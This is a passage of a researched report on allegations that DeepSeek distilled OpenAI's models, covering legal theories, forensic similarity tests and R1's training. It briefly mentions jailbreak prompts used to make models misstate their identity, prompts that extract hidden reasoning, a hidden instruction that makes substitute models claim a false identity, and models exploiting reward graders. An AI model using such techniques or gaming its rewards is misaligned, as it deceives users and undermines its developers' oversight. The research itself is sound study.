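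The committee said "U.S. industry leaders" had told it they had "high confidence" that "this has occurred". It did not name them or say how they knew, and "this" could refer to the accounts alone or to distillation as well. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) attributed the phrase to OpenAI. OpenAI may have been one of the companies, but the words are not in the passage from its letter. The source matters because OpenAI could inspect its own accounts, while an executive at another company might have been repeating a common belief in the industry.

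The committee was also inconsistent about how sure it was. It headed the section "DeepSeek's Potential Unauthorized Distillation of U.S. AI Models", but wrote there that it had determined that distillation was "highly likely" and that it violated American companies' terms of service. In the executive summary, it kept "highly likely" but called the techniques "unlawful" and described DeepSeek as "stealing". The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), expressed no doubt and described a model "trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models".

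Claims Journal reported the next day that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy had not immediately responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek had still not replied to Huot-Marchand when her article appeared on 1 May.

On 7 May another House committee heard an even stronger version of the accusation. In his written testimony, *Protecting Our Edge*, Jensen (2025) first described the distillation of OpenAI's models as an allegation by OpenAI. Two paragraphs later he stated as fact that DeepSeek had used chatbots to "bombard" ChatGPT with questions, trained on the answers and so brought the cost of R1 down to as little as $6 million. That figure resembles DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3, and OpenAI had said only that distillation can lower costs. Jensen worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that had published a warning against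 this sort of account in March. DeepSeek had made "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own", according to the passage Huot-Marchand quoted, and policymakers would be making "a great mistake" if they attributed its achievements to theft and propaganda.

### Breach of contract

The committee did not name a statute that DeepSeek had broken by distilling American models. The only legal text it quoted on the subject was a clause from OpenAI's terms of use, which forbids customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing models, extracting data automatically, or using the service to learn about the underlying models. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher model and on what contracts and statutes limit that access.

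If OpenAI's letter was accurate, DeepSeek's employees very probably broke the terms. Hulse, Newby and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, that unauthorised distillation would likely be a breach. The text the committee chose was slightly off. It cited a version dated 11 December 2024, after most of the autumn in which Microsoft saw the suspicious activity. A ban on automated extraction also makes little sense for API customers, who pay for automated access. But OpenAI's 2023 business terms already banned using output to build competing models, so these details don't excuse DeepSeek.

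Breaking a contract is a private wrong for which the other party can sue, not a crime. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that it does not automatically breach a wider statute either. Calling it "stealing" needs more support than calling it "unlawful", which is defensible in loose usage.

Some scholars doubt that OpenAI could enforce the contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, published the month before R1 came out, Henderson and Lemley (2024) noted that AI companies had suspended accounts but that none had sought money or a court order to enforce such terms. They thought the companies had good reason not to, because they probably don't own the output of their models. Similarly, a dictionary publisher can't stop a reader from using a word she looked up, because the publisher doesn't own the word.

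Henderson and Lemley's legal argument rests on a doctrine called copyright preemption. Under this doctrine, state law, including contract law, may not create a right equivalent to copyright over material that federal copyright law leaves free to copy. Some American courts therefore refuse to enforce a promise not to copy unprotected material, but others will enforce it, so the result could depend on where OpenAI sued. Henderson and Lemley expected courts to be less willing to enforce bans on building competing products than bans on harmful uses. After the accusations against DeepSeek, Lemley, a professor at Stanford, applied the argument to OpenAI's terms. He said in Business Insider's *OpenAI Has Little Legal Recourse Against DeepSeek, Tech Law Experts Say* (2025) that they were "likely unenforceable" because DeepSeek had taken nothing that OpenAI held copyright in and courts generally won't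 enforce a bare agreement not to compete.

Henderson and Lemley also thought courts would be right to refuse, since such terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. They conceded that this would leave AI companies with fewer ways to stop harmful misuse, and wanted legislatures to deal with that misuse directly.

Even if a court were willing to enforce the clause, OpenAI would have to prove its case. According to Monash Lens, a company would need to show who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. Aliases make it difficult to show who acted and under which account. To show harm, OpenAI would have to address whether the outputs went into R1 and made it better, which its letter left open.

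### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright is OpenAI's weakest argument. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. Courts have rejected a copyright claim made on behalf of a monkey that photographed itself, and a model's answer to a mathematics problem similarly lacks a human author. OpenAI's terms also give customers ownership of the output, so any copyright would probably belong to them.

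Lawyers disagree more about trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits taking one by improper means, but it does not count reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by examining it, as improper. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats a leading model's weights as clearly protected. But DeepSeek is not accused of taking OpenAI's weights, and it is harder to say whether answers that a company sells to the public can be secret, or whether collecting them in bulk is more than reverse engineering.

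Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed. Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, sees a real possibility that DeepSeek could be liable. She points to software cases in which courts treated automated data collection as an improper way of acquiring trade secrets, especially where the website's terms forbade it. She writes that the law might or might not condone distillation, but if DeepSeek's claim to have developed its model independently is false, trade secret law "could provide an avenue for legal liability". Toner told the Senate that distillation might qualify as a trade-secret violation to the extent that it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

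The precedent most helpful to OpenAI is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from the internet. Anybody could look up one quote, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of the plaintiff's private database to threaten its business. By analogy, a million answers from o1 might reveal something OpenAI had kept secret, even though one answer reveals nothing.

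Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code, and that distillation involves neither. This seems right for ordinary answers. Collecting a million of o1's answers does not give someone o1's weights, whereas each insurance quote was a piece of the database, so someone who collected enough quotes ended up with the database.

The argument changes if DeepSeek obtained o1's hidden reasoning, which ordinary customers could not see. Sokhansanj accepts that the case "would be different" if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning chains, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI's 2025 letter may have alleged this in its most legally important claim, but the term it used, "reasoning outputs", is vague.

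### Computer misuse

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to see. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a user breaks the second rule only by entering an area that is off limits to him. Having a bad reason for looking at information he is allowed to see isn't enough. A paying customer who secretly intends to build a rival model has a bad purpose but hasn't entered an area that is off limits.

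Evading a barrier is more serious. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. By analogy, a DeepSeek employee who opened a new account under a false name after OpenAI had closed the old one would be at legal risk. The committee alleged that aliases were used but did not say whether anyone had returned after losing access. The law is less certain if someone used a false name from the start to get past OpenAI's exclusion of China. It is also less certain if someone writes a prompt that makes a model output its hidden reasoning, because that user has a valid account and gets around a restriction inside the model.

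The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, says a campaign that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls likely violates the Act. The House committee alleged the use of dozens of accounts. OpenAI's 2026 memo describes ways of getting around its access restrictions. This conduct is closer to what the Act prohibits than anything described in the published part of the 2025 letter.

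### Lawsuits

OpenAI does not appear to have sued DeepSeek. The House committee sent Nvidia a letter demanding information about the company's chip sales, but none of the committee's recommendations called for a prosecution over distillation. The committee asked only that a federal agency develop security standards to help AI companies protect their models against distillation and other risks.

Another company, OpenEvidence, did try to test the law. On 26 February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway, alleging that extracting data from a generative AI model was misappropriation of trade secrets, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. Sokhansanj mentions a suit over jailbreaking (using prompts to get round a model's restrictions) that settled before a court reached the merits. In June 2026 Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told the New York Times that it was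 "not clear" whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Some scholars thought it violated the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the newspaper reported, but courts had not explicitly decided.

A case that OpenAI won that month shows how much evidence it might need. Elon Musk's company xAI had accused it of acquiring trade secrets from an engineer during a recruiting presentation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim, partly because xAI had pleaded no facts to rule out innocent explanations for what OpenAI's staff had understood. In a case against DeepSeek, OpenAI would have to rule out innocent explanations itself, such as that an employee only wanted to compare two models' answers.

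Winning in court might not achieve much. Tishler told the newspaper that conduct outside the United States would be "very challenging" to address in an American court, and the Center for Data Innovation made the same point about prosecuting individuals in China.

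## Tests of whether DeepSeek's models write like OpenAI's

In its letter to the House committee, OpenAI said that R1 shared phrase patterns with OpenAI's models, but the published part of the letter contained no examples. Outsiders could still look for a resemblance, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and ask them and ChatGPT the same questions. They had started doing this before R1 came out.

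### V3 calls itself ChatGPT

Within days of V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT. When one asked what model it was, it replied "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. On 27 December the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported asking eight times. V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in five answers and DeepSeek-V3 in three. With so few answers, the true rate of claiming to be ChatGPT could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine in ten.

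Reporters saw the same behaviour in their own tests. In TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, V3 identified itself as a version of the GPT-4 model released in 2023. When asked about DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. These instructions are weaker evidence than V3 identifying itself as GPT-4, since the web has many guides to OpenAI's API and DeepSeek had designed its own API to accept requests in the same format.

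A language model cannot look up who made it, so it gives whatever name its training has made most likely. V3's answers therefore suggest that its training data contained a good deal of text linking chatbots with the name ChatGPT, but they don't show how that text got there. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro had claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Google had little reason to copy a Baidu model, so the mistake more likely came from Chinese web pages.

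### How web pages could cause the same mistake

Developers first train a base model on a vast amount of general text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. According to Neowin, V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If one token in 10,000 came from ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, that would be 1.48 billion tokens, or about 3 million answers of 500 tokens each. V3 could therefore have been trained on more than three times as many ChatGPT answers as the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's small reasoning models, even if nobody at DeepSeek had collected answers directly from OpenAI.

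Now suppose that 80% of the web pages on which a chatbot states its name say "ChatGPT" and the other 20% say something else. If the model gives "ChatGPT" a probability of $p$, its average loss at that word is

$$L(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln(1-p)$$

The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.50 when $p$ is 0.8 and 0.64 when $p$ is 0.95. It is lowest at exactly 0.8, so training pushes the base model towards saying "ChatGPT" four times out of five. Hardly any page would say "DeepSeek-V3", because the pages predate that model. DeepSeek would have to teach the model its name afterwards with examples of its own. If it used too few, the model would sometimes give one name and sometimes the other, as V3 did for Beyer.

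The percentages are invented, but DeepSeek later acknowledged that its web data would have included AI-written text, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Measurements of other companies' models also suggest that web text can have this effect.

### Counting identity slips

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, January 2025) made the most systematic count of how often models misidentify themselves. The researchers, from Chinese institutions including the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and Peking University, asked models questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" inside jailbreak prompts, often role-play scenarios. A program kept rewriting the prompts to find versions that made the model contradict its official identity. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers.

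V3 identified itself as another known model in 25% of its answers, and R1 did so in 29%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. When the researchers excluded prompts containing identity-related words, which might have suggested the answer, the rates fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1.

Lee and colleagues treat a high rate as a possible sign of distillation, but their own results cast doubt on this. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B slipped in 28.8% of answers, more often than V3. Lee and colleagues point to AI-written text on the public web as a likely source of slips in base models, and for Llama this is easier to believe than a secret collection effort by Meta. A company can then train away nearly all the slips, whatever caused them. Llama's assistant version slipped in 8.2% of answers, and for one of Alibaba's Qwen models the rate fell from 20.8% in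 the base version to 0.1% in the assistant version.

The count can also miss a model that did learn from OpenAI. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) names GPT-4 as the teacher of Microsoft's phi-4. Yet phi-4 did not have the highest slip rate, and most of its answers named Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI, as its developer. Lee and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had deliberately curated what the model learned about its identity. The slip rate therefore depends on how carefully a company handled its model's identity as well as on where the data came from.

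*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that V4.1 Flash, a much later DeepSeek model, called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. DeepSeek apparently took little care to prevent this, even after the story had been reported worldwide. A company trying to hide copying would probably have fixed it first. Tian was studying how to catch resellers who secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, and judged a model's statements about its identity useless for this purpose because a single hidden instruction made every substitute claim to be the model the customer had paid for.

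### Scoring the similarity of answers

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's. They used general questions, mathematics problems and ordinary user requests, and had a judge model score each pair of answers from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar) on style, logic and content. As a check, they counted the two-word sequences the answers shared.

| Model | Judge's score against GPT-4o | Shared word pairs |
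|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

V3 was fairly close to GPT-4o on the judge's score, though Qwen-Max was closer. On word pairs shared with GPT-4o, V3 ranked below phi-4 and Mistral Large 2 and only just above Llama. Its resemblance to GPT-4o therefore depends on the measure, but V3 did not stand out on either.

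R1's result looks worse for DeepSeek. On mathematics problems, with OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, R1 scored 4.679, level with OpenAI's o1-mini (4.676) and ahead of a Gemini reasoning model (4.425). But the score can be checked against the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, since their teacher is known. The largest of them scored 3.783 with R1 as the reference and 3.757 with o1-preview. A score that barely distinguishes a model's real teacher from another company's model can't identify R1's teacher either. Good solutions to the same mathematics problem share many steps, regardless of their source.

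The researchers did show that the similarity score rises with imitation. They trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data for three rounds, and its score on one set of questions rose from 3.554 after the first round to 4.222 after the third. But they measured this on the same data they had trained it on, where one would expect a large effect.

### Copyleaks' study of writing style

Other researchers have used classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model by its writing habits. Some of these habits are obvious, though most are not. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 200 mathematics answers from each of several models. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66. One of Tian's classifiers uses counts of short sequences of words and characters,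 along with 43 measures of style. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature, then estimates how likely each model is to have written a new text.

Such classifiers can be very accurate when they are trained on examples from every model they have to distinguish. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell apart ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The patterns were mainly in word choice and remained when another model rewrote or translated the text. So DeepSeek's writing has a recognisable style, even if that style is close to ChatGPT's.

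Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, used classifiers that were not trained on DeepSeek's writing. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers on English text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. They accepted a classification only when all three agreed. On 200,000 test texts from those families, the classifiers failed to agree on about 1%, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

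They then had four models unfamiliar to the classifiers answer the same 13,000 prompts. The classifiers unanimously attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI and disagreed on nearly all the rest. They disagreed on 99.3% of phi-4's texts and on every text from xAI's Grok-1. For Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, they disagreed on 65% of the texts but unanimously attributed 26% to OpenAI and 8.8% to Llama.

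The 0.04% error rate that news reports quoted beside the result for R1 applies only to text from the four model families the classifiers were trained on. The classifiers had no "DeepSeek" label, so disagreement among them was the only indication that a text came from another family. A classifier trained only on Llama and Claude might attribute any text with "Step" headings to Llama, even if another model wrote it. If the 0.04% rate had applied to Mixtral, the classifiers would have wrongly attributed about five of its 13,000 texts to OpenAI, but they attributed about 3,400. Either Mixtral was also trained on OpenAI's text or the error rate for unfamiliar models is far higher than 0.04%.

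The controls were also a poor choice. Tech Economy's *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI’s Model?* took phi-4's result as a sign of "independent training", but phi-4 is acknowledged to have been trained on output from an OpenAI model, which the test failed to detect. Grok-1 was easy to tell apart because xAI had released it as a base model, without the training that gives chatbots their characteristic manner.

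Chatbots also write like one another in general. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025), a detector given samples from one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.87 at recognising that model's writing, where 1 is perfect. When given samples from a Mistral model instead, it still scored 0.82 at recognising the Qwen model's writing. In *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's output was most similar to Gemini's and Claude's, but the models were sorting short texts into categories, so the result is weak evidence about their prose.

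The gap between 74.2% for R1 and 26% for Mixtral is still large, so it is reasonable to conclude that R1's English prose in early 2025 was close to OpenAI's. Bitton and colleagues did not identify which features were responsible. In Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT*, Nisan, who heads data science at Copyleaks, said the similarity "doesn't definitively prove" that DeepSeek is a derivative.

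### R1-0528 and Gemini

In late May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, which some people thought now sounded like Google's Gemini. Sam Paech, a developer in Melbourne who builds tests of AI models' emotional intelligence, published what he presented as evidence that DeepSeek had trained it on Gemini's output. He found that it favoured words and expressions similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wiggers (2025), in *DeepSeek may have used Google’s Gemini to train its latest model*, said this was not a "smoking gun", but reported that another developer had raised a similar suspicion.

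This kind of comparison typically starts by finding the words a model uses much more often than people do. If a human writer uses a word once in 100,000 words and a model uses it 20 times, the word goes on the model's list. Two models whose lists share many words probably learned from similar text. The comparison can't show which model learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third source. Wiggers gave no error rate for Paech's version of it.

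Web pages are a less convincing explanation for R1-0528 than for V3, because DeepSeek built R1-0528 on the same base model as the first R1. A change of style between January and May must therefore have come from later training. That training could have included Gemini's answers, whether DeepSeek collected them itself or found them in a public dataset. It could also have been more reinforcement learning, or new examples from DeepSeek's staff. If Paech was right, R1-0528 is evidence about DeepSeek's training practices but doesn't support OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

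### Comparing R1 with an older DeepSeek model

The tests so far ask how much two models resemble each other. Rawat and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, thought this was the wrong comparison and asked whether a model had moved towards a possible teacher since an earlier model from the same family. They score each candidate teacher's answer $y$ like this:

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

Here $\ell_S(y)$ is the suspected student's average loss per token when it predicts the answer $y$, and $\ell_R(y)$ is the same figure for the earlier, related model used as the reference. A high score means that the student predicts the teacher's text much better than the reference does.

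Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.7 on teacher A's answers and 0.6 on teacher B's, while the reference's losses are 1.2 and 0.8. A is the likelier teacher, because the suspect improves on the reference by 0.5 on A's answers and only 0.2 on B's. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers because they are easier to predict.

The correction made a large difference in tests on 19 small models that Rawat and colleagues trained from known teachers. Given four candidate teachers, their method almost always identified the right one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without the reference, loss alone identified the right teacher for 29% of the students of one Llama model and for none of the other students. A common measure of similarity in meaning was right for all of Llama's students and for none of those trained from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Rawat and colleagues' method also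 correctly identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's small reasoning models.

Rawat and colleagues then applied it to R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidates. QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, is an open reasoning model that shows its full reasoning, so this result would also fit OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had trained on the output of open models. QwQ may itself have learned from o1, so R1 could have acquired o1's traits through it.

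Two of their other experiments give reason to distrust the ranking. In one, they hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, and the method no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of its students. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the method had to work with o1's summaries and answers. The other experiment showed that the choice of reference model matters. For one set of students, replacing an assistant model with its base version as the reference cut the accuracy from 100% to zero with one of two teachers. The reference for R1 was a base model, the small and much older DeepSeek-MoE-16B. V3 was much more closely related to R1, but if it had already been trained on text from OpenAI's models, using it as the reference could have hidden the signal they were looking for.

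The researchers found a second clue in o1's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set, such as "•". They gave each model o1's answers twice, once with the real characters and once with plain-text codes in their place, and measured how much the codes raised the loss relative to the reference. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 in four models they had trained on o1's answers, between −0.073 and 0.037 in models with no expected connection to o1, and 0.937 in R1.

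R1's gap was nearly thirteen times as large as any produced by deliberate distillation, so it probably has some other cause as well. One possible cause is that R1 was compared with a distant reference model, which can inflate the gap. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.32 when compared with its smaller sibling and 0.83 when compared with GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. Newer models may also use more of these characters in general, since all three Gemma 3 models among the controls had small positive gaps and the older Gemma and Llama models had no significant gaps.

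The method is even less reliable at deciding whether any distillation took place. When Rawat and colleagues tested it on a teacher model they had not used to set the threshold, it was right 60.5% of the time. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. They call their work on R1 "a preliminary exploration". One of them works for OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, but the team published its code so that others can repeat the test.

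### A test that would need OpenAI's records

Researchers have mostly tested other methods on models whose teachers were already known. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that student models keep some of their teacher's grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the reasoning of R1's small students and can identify their teacher "to some extent". Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, looked for the questions used in distillation. A distilled model tends to be almost certain of more of its words when it answers a question it was trained on.

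Chen and Du's *Poster* (2026), a short study of distillation as a statistical test, uses the method closest to what a court might want. They took 500 questions and trained 50 small models on a teacher model's reasoning and 50 others on ordinary reference answers. They measured whether a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning more like the first group or the second. The two groups were hard to tell apart on a single question but separated perfectly over all 500. The test correctly classified every suspect as distilled or independent.

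OpenAI is in a better position than anyone to try this on R1. The test needs questions that the suspect trained on, and OpenAI may have them in the records of the accounts it blocked. It also has o1's hidden reasoning, and R1's weights are public. But the test would be very expensive. With $M$ independently trained models for comparison, the lowest false-alarm probability it can give is $1/(M+1)$, so getting below 5% takes at least 20 of them and, in Chen and Du's design, 20 distilled ones as well. R1 has 671 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion for their suspects. The test also assumes that the comparison models went through the same training as the suspect, which would be hard to arrange because DeepSeek has not published its training data. OpenAI has not published any such test.

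### What resemblance can prove

A resemblance is weaker evidence of copying if it would often occur without any. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers through the API. She expects V3 to call itself ChatGPT 90% of the time if DeepSeek did this, and 60% of the time if V3 was trained only on web text. After seeing the slip, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%. These numbers are guesses, but Llama's slips suggest that the 60% for web text alone shouldn't be replaced with a very low number.

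A close match between R1's reasoning and o1's hidden reasoning would be much stronger evidence of copying, because OpenAI never published that reasoning and R1 could hardly have learned much of it from web pages. OpenAI's letter may have referred to such a match, but outsiders can't check how close it was or whether other reasoning models matched as well.

A lack of resemblance would not clear DeepSeek either. Copyleaks' classifiers failed to detect that phi-4 had learned from an OpenAI model, and if DeepSeek used OpenAI's models only for grading, that might leave little trace in R1's style.

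Even a certain match would not show how much R1 gained from OpenAI's text. Rawat and colleagues repeated their test at intervals while training a small model, and could correctly identify its teacher after only 32 examples. Training on that few answers from OpenAI could not account for R1's results in mathematics and programming.

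## DeepSeek's own account of how R1 was trained

Only DeepSeek's staff know for certain how R1 was trained. The company described the training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, when it released the model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account, appeared in Nature on 17 September after peer review. DeepSeek added much of the new detail to the original paper in January 2026.

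DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot confirm this account. But DeepSeek names the source of the text or the rewards at most stages, so readers can see where it could have used another company's model.

### The V3 base model

R1 began as V3-Base, which is V3 before its training as an assistant. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base's training text came only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek adds that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

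DeepSeek therefore accepts that V3 may have learned something from OpenAI's models, but says it did not set out to collect their answers. In particular, it says it did not intentionally include any synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last part of this first stage of training, and that all the text in that phase came from crawling the web. Developers often save their best data for the cooldown, so a collection of ChatGPT answers would have been especially useful there.

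DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that date is right, the OpenAI text on those web pages came from ordinary chat models such as GPT-4, and the base model could not have picked up o1's way of reasoning from the web.

### R1-Zero and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek next trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone to produce a model called R1-Zero. It skipped the usual first step of showing the model worked examples because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek told the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it for following this format and for answering correctly. A program checked mathematical answers against a reference answer and ran the model's code on test cases.

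To turn these rewards into training, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model answers each question several times, and the method scores each answer against the others in the group. This score is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how widely they vary.

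Suppose the model answers "What is 7 × 8?" four times, with 54, 56, 63 and 48. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage of the correct answer is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and that of each wrong answer is (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answer and all the reasoning before it more likely, and the three wrong ones less likely. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.58, so the method gives more weight to a rare success than to a routine one. DeepSeek also limits how much a single training step can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

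If all four answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature article, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. So the method needs a base model that can already guess correctly reasonably often.

DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times. At the start of training, it solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. If it has only a 1% chance of solving the problem, the chance of at least one right answer falls to 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups of answers because all 16 are wrong.

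OpenAI's models may have contributed to R1-Zero indirectly. Science News suggested that V3-Base might have been good at guessing because its web data included text from OpenAI's or other companies' models. DeepSeek gives a similar but more general explanation. It says the base model had been trained on a large amount of written reasoning about mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among.

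After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, and its reasoning had become much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. OpenAI's letter to Congress had cited similar "reasoning structures" as a sign of copying, but according to DeepSeek, R1-Zero learned to stop and check its work without examples to imitate.

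DeepSeek had little use for another company's model at this stage. R1-Zero learned from text it generated itself, and DeepSeek avoided using a model to grade reasoning because the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. OpenAI's models could still have supplied problems or reference answers, but DeepSeek says the mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, where answers are normally available, and that an older DeepSeek model helped write the tests for programming problems.

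### The starter examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning.

To make these examples, DeepSeek says it first had R1-Zero solve each problem several times and kept the solutions that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. DeepSeek then showed these rewrites to "an LLM" (a large language model), which rewrote more reasoning in the same way, and people checked the results. It also used V3 to polish the text and translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

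DeepSeek does not name the model that did the rewriting. It may well have been V3, which DeepSeek says a few sentences later it used for similar work. But the description also fits ChatGPT, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees in its letter of using its models to "transform" training data.

The starter examples also shaped how R1 sounds. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek wanted R1 to write "I" because users found this more engaging, and says the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. If the annotators or the unnamed model had imitated o1, R1 could have picked up o1's phrases from the starter examples. This would not take much text, since the Berkeley-led test of distillation could identify a small model's teacher after only 32 examples.

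R1's mathematical ability doesn't seem to have come from the starter examples. The model trained on them solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, far fewer than R1-Zero. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and the score rose to 74.0%.

### The 800,000 examples and the final training

DeepSeek next assembled the roughly 800,000 examples that it also used to train its six small reasoning models. About 600,000 of them involve reasoning. For these, DeepSeek had the partly trained R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. It checked some answers with a program and had V3 judge others against a reference answer.

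The reasoning examples therefore came from an earlier version of R1 itself. An OpenAI model could have been used as the judge instead of V3 without leaving much trace in the text.

The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took some of them from the set it had used to turn V3-Base into the V3 chatbot. If that set contained answers from ChatGPT, R1 learned from them too. DeepSeek's statement that it used no synthetic data concerns only the base model, so it doesn't rule this out.

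In the final stage, DeepSeek ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Programs continued to check mathematics and code. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. To train the helpfulness model, it had V3 compare each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used these reward models only for the last 400 steps because it had found that using them for longer could raise the reward while making the model worse at programming.

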